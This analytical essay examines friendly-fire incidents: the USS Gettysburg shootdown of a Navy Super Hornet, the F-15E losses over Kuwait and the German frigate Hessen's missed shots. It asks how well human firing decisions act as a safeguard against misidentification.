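In the week before the shootdown, Mode 5, the encrypted IFF mode that has replaced Mode 4, failed an average of 11 times a day, according to the watch officer's log. Five more failures and resets followed in the final five hours before it. Nobody reported them to the carrier, although the group's standing orders required every American ship to have a fully working IFF system. Link 16 was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00.

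TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know that IFF was out. That was worse than having no IFF, because they could take missing replies as evidence of an enemy. Suppose that a working system gets replies from 98 of every 100 friendly aircraft and from no missiles, and that a crew thinks a track is equally likely to be either. If the track does not reply, the chance that it is a missile rises from 50 to 98 per cent. If the ship's own equipment is broken, the ship gets no replies from any track, so the chance stays at 50 per cent.

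The crew also had reason to expect that the next unknown track would be hostile. Observers on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, although fighters on patrol, tankers and a radar aircraft were still in the air. The Houthis had fired drones and cruise missiles at the group that evening, and about two hours before the shootdown two cruisers had each fired an SM-2 at an incoming missile.

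Other sources of information were also weak. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the launches so that the helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The cruiser's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the strike briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the distances at which fighters and ships were to hand targets over to each other. During the evening, the carrier also reassigned some strike aircraft to air defence. This surprised Hodges, who called his superiors to object.

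Breaking Defense reported that investigators found the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This resembles automation bias, but the screens showed the aircraft as unknown, and people, not the computer, concluded that they were missiles.

### Why the second look failed

Unlike the Patriot batteries of 2003, the carrier's staff had a picture of the sky that contradicted the misidentification. At 23:25 the group's military lawyer noticed blue tracks, the colour for friendly forces, on what Gettysburg had called a cruise missile. The first Super Hornet was flying at 300 knots at 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, so somebody on Truman knew that a friendly aircraft was coming in to land, much as air traffic control had reportedly known about the Tornado.

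Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy has a code word, "bittersweet", for possible friendly fire. Yet the battle watch captain, who supervised the watch for the carrier group's command, gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. TWZ writes that people did call for a ceasefire, but others ignored the calls or did not hear them. Both accounts can be true if the calls came from people who could not give the order.

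According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), the investigators thought the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot. They also found that people on watch across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident.

This is a demanding standard for the second shot. If the lawyer noticed the blue tracks only after the first launch, the staff had well under a minute to tell the admiral, get an order to Gettysburg and have the crew obey it. The staff would have had a better chance before the first launch if anyone had compared the reported track with the carrier's own picture. The five minutes of silence afterwards could not have affected the first two missiles, but it left every other aircraft in the air at risk from a third.

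The investigators wrote that the cruiser's captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They criticised a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up firmly when a superior seems to be making a mistake. They also thought physical and psychological factors might have impaired the team's grasp of events.

The second decision had the same weaknesses as the first. The captain was working with the same team, the IFF system was still down, and he still believed that friendly aircraft had landed. He had also already treated an almost identical track as a missile, and forty seconds was hardly enough time to learn whether he had been right. If he took the first track for one missile of a pair, the second would have seemed to confirm it.

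Lack of practice together probably made it harder for anyone to object. Gettysburg operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. A group official complained that the main joint exercise had lasted two days, which was too short to find that a procedure failed and try another. A crew that rarely works with the carrier's aircraft is less likely to recognise two of them making a normal approach, and an officer on the carrier may hesitate to overrule a cruiser's captain he hardly knows.

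### The third aircraft

Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. Air Force Times describes it as another Super Hornet that the ship targeted, while Task & Purpose says only that the ship tracked it. Neither explains why the ship did not fire.

Perhaps somebody on Gettysburg recognised the third aircraft, or the radio calls finally got through. In either case, a person would have stopped a wrong shot, which is the purpose of the safeguard. But the aircraft may also have been too far away, flying in a direction that posed no threat, or shown as a friend on the ship's screens. The crew would then have had no reason to fire, and the lack of a shot would not be evidence that anyone had refused.

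If the engagement mode required an order for each shot, the firing crew's doubt or confusion would have been enough to prevent the third missile from being fired. But without the redacted passages, it is impossible to tell whether the need for consent saved the third aircrew.

### What the Navy changed

Hodges lost his command in January 2025. The Navy says it took other disciplinary measures but has not named the people or the penalties. It told reporters that it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown, and that the IFF problem also affected ships other than cruisers. It also introduced 15 training measures. US Fleet Forces Command blamed the misidentification mainly on people, citing the shortage of joint training, poor cohesion in the group and the lack of backup on the cruiser.

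These repairs give the captain better information and make it more likely that someone will question him. Shukla also reports tighter air defence procedures and a sharp reduction in flying after the accident, but gives no details. He argues that command by negation suits a group whose systems all work, and that commanders should have imposed closer control once they knew about the faults. But the carrier's staff did not know the extent of the IFF failures, so this rule would have helped only if someone on Gettysburg had reported them first.

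### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three US Air Force F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait at 07:03 local time on 2 March 2026 (23:03 on 1 March, US Eastern time) during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. In a statement quoted by Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the aircraft down by mistake during fighting that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

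The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles, one at each aircraft. According to a Greek news report by Zougla, the newspaper relied on three unnamed people who knew the inquiry's first findings, and Reuters could not verify the account. Central Command declined to comment further.

The two versions do not necessarily conflict, since a country's air defences include its fighters as well as its ground-based missiles. Kuwait also has Patriot batteries, but neither Central Command nor the newspaper's sources blamed a Patriot for these losses. No public evidence establishes that any weapon fired automatically.

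If the newspaper's sources are right, a person launched each missile. The sources said Kuwaiti forces were on high alert after a drone attack, and somebody declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar. It is unclear whether the pilot decided this himself or a controller on the ground told him. If a controller told him, the pilot was in much the same position as a Patriot operator who consents to fire at a track that the computer has already labelled.

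New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* asks whether the crew or software receiving the IFF signals failed to recognise them. The question is sensible, but the title's link to AI is speculative. The F-15Es may have transmitted nothing, the Kuwaitis may have been unable to read their replies, or somebody may have fired without checking.

*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (Valduga, 2026) reports that, by late September 2026, data compiled by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, listed the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire. The data show how the United States classifies the losses, but they don't identify who fired or explain why. Neither government appears to have published a final report.

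### The German frigate

In February 2024, ten months before the Gettysburg shootdown, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American drone over the Red Sea. The crew could not identify the drone and concluded it was a threat. Both missiles missed because of an unspecified "technical error", according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Shoots Down F/A-18 Fighter in Friendly Fire Incident*. A German defence ministry spokesman said it became clear only in hindsight that the drone was not hostile.

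The crew's judgement failed again, and the target survived only because the weapon malfunctioned. The drone had no pilot aboard, so shooting it down would not have killed any friendly aircrew, but a crew that cannot identify an aircraft may not know whether anyone is in it. The ministry did not say which allies the crew had consulted or how the ship's firing controls were set.

The table treats the three aircraft tracked by Gettysburg separately, because each had a different outcome.

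| Case | Weapon | Engagement mode | Human act before launch | Identification failure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessen, US drone, February 2024 | Two ship-launched missiles | Unknown | Crew judged the drone a threat; the exact order is unknown | Crew could not identify it; reason unknown | Both missiles missed |
| Gettysburg, first F/A-18F, December 2024 | SM-2 | Unknown; an order for each shot is likely | Captain decided to engage | IFF failing; crew took an unknown track for a cruise missile | Aircraft destroyed; both crew ejected |
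| Gettysburg, second F/A-18F | SM-2 | Unknown; an order for each shot is likely | Captain decided to engage | Same as the first | Near miss; aircraft landed |
| Gettysburg, third aircraft | None fired | Unknown | No launch; unknown whether anyone refused one | Unknown | Unharmed |
| Kuwait, three F-15Es, March 2026 | Unknown; unnamed sources say three missiles from an F/A-18 | Unknown | Unknown; a pilot's launches if those sources are right | Somebody declared them hostile; role of IFF unknown | Three aircraft destroyed; all six crew ejected |

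Human judgement appears to have contributed to most of these mistakes, but the table cannot show that people make worse decisions than automatic modes. It includes only cases where something went wrong or nearly did, and nobody has published what Aegis would have done with the same tracks under automatic rules.

### The missing denominator

Measuring how well the safeguard works requires knowing how often people refused a possible shot at a friendly aircraft. If R is the number of correct refusals and W the number of wrong launches, the success rate is R / (R + W). Accident reports supply W. With two wrong launches, the rate would be 80 per cent if crews had correctly refused eight other shots, and 99 per cent if they had refused 198.

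Even on Gettysburg, the share of wrong shots that people stopped depends on how the events are counted. It is one in three if the crew considered firing at the third aircraft and refused, and none in two if nobody considered firing at it. The two launches could also be counted as a single mistake, which would make the share one in two if the crew refused the third shot. Similarly, the three losses over Kuwait may all have resulted from one judgement that the formation was hostile.

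The IFF log suggests that some refusals to fire may have gone unrecorded. Failures averaged 11 a day, or about 77 in the week before the shootdown. Some may have left a friendly aircraft unidentified on Gettysburg's screens while the crew correctly held fire. Others may have happened when no friendly aircraft was near, or when one was flying away from the ship and nobody would have considered firing. The log counts equipment faults, so it does not distinguish these cases.

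The Houthis had tried to attack the Navy's ships more than 200 times since October 2023, according to a chart in the investigation. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting by the time the Navy published its findings. These figures show how often crews may have faced real threats and how many crews could have made a mistake, but not how many friendly aircraft those crews examined and spared.

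A correct decision to hold fire seldom leaves much to publish, because there is no wreck and usually no inquiry, and the crew may never learn whose aircraft it was. Reports may also have to stay secret, because they could teach an enemy how to make a missile look like a friendly aircraft. In 2003 a Patriot battery held fire on a night when it might have shot at a second F/A-18, and this became public only because soldiers told a reporter. In 2024 Central Command's first announcement left out even the near miss and mentioned only the aircraft that Gettysburg had destroyed.

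The Navy could use its own recordings, if ships keep them, to estimate how often friendly tracks look like threats. Investigators could count the tracks that a crew or computer had labelled unknown or hostile, that came within range and appeared to threaten the ship, and that later proved friendly. They could then count how often the crew fired on those tracks, and run the same tracks through Aegis in an automatic mode to see how often it would have fired. The difference would measure the effect of the human decision. Investigators would also have to count the real missiles that crews let through, to check that the crews were not simply reluctant to shoot.

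To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews let through no more than 1 per cent of wrong shots, the Navy would need about 300 independent cases without a failure. After n such cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 / n. Exercises could supply some of the cases, but only if the crews did not know in advance that friendly aircraft would appear as missiles.
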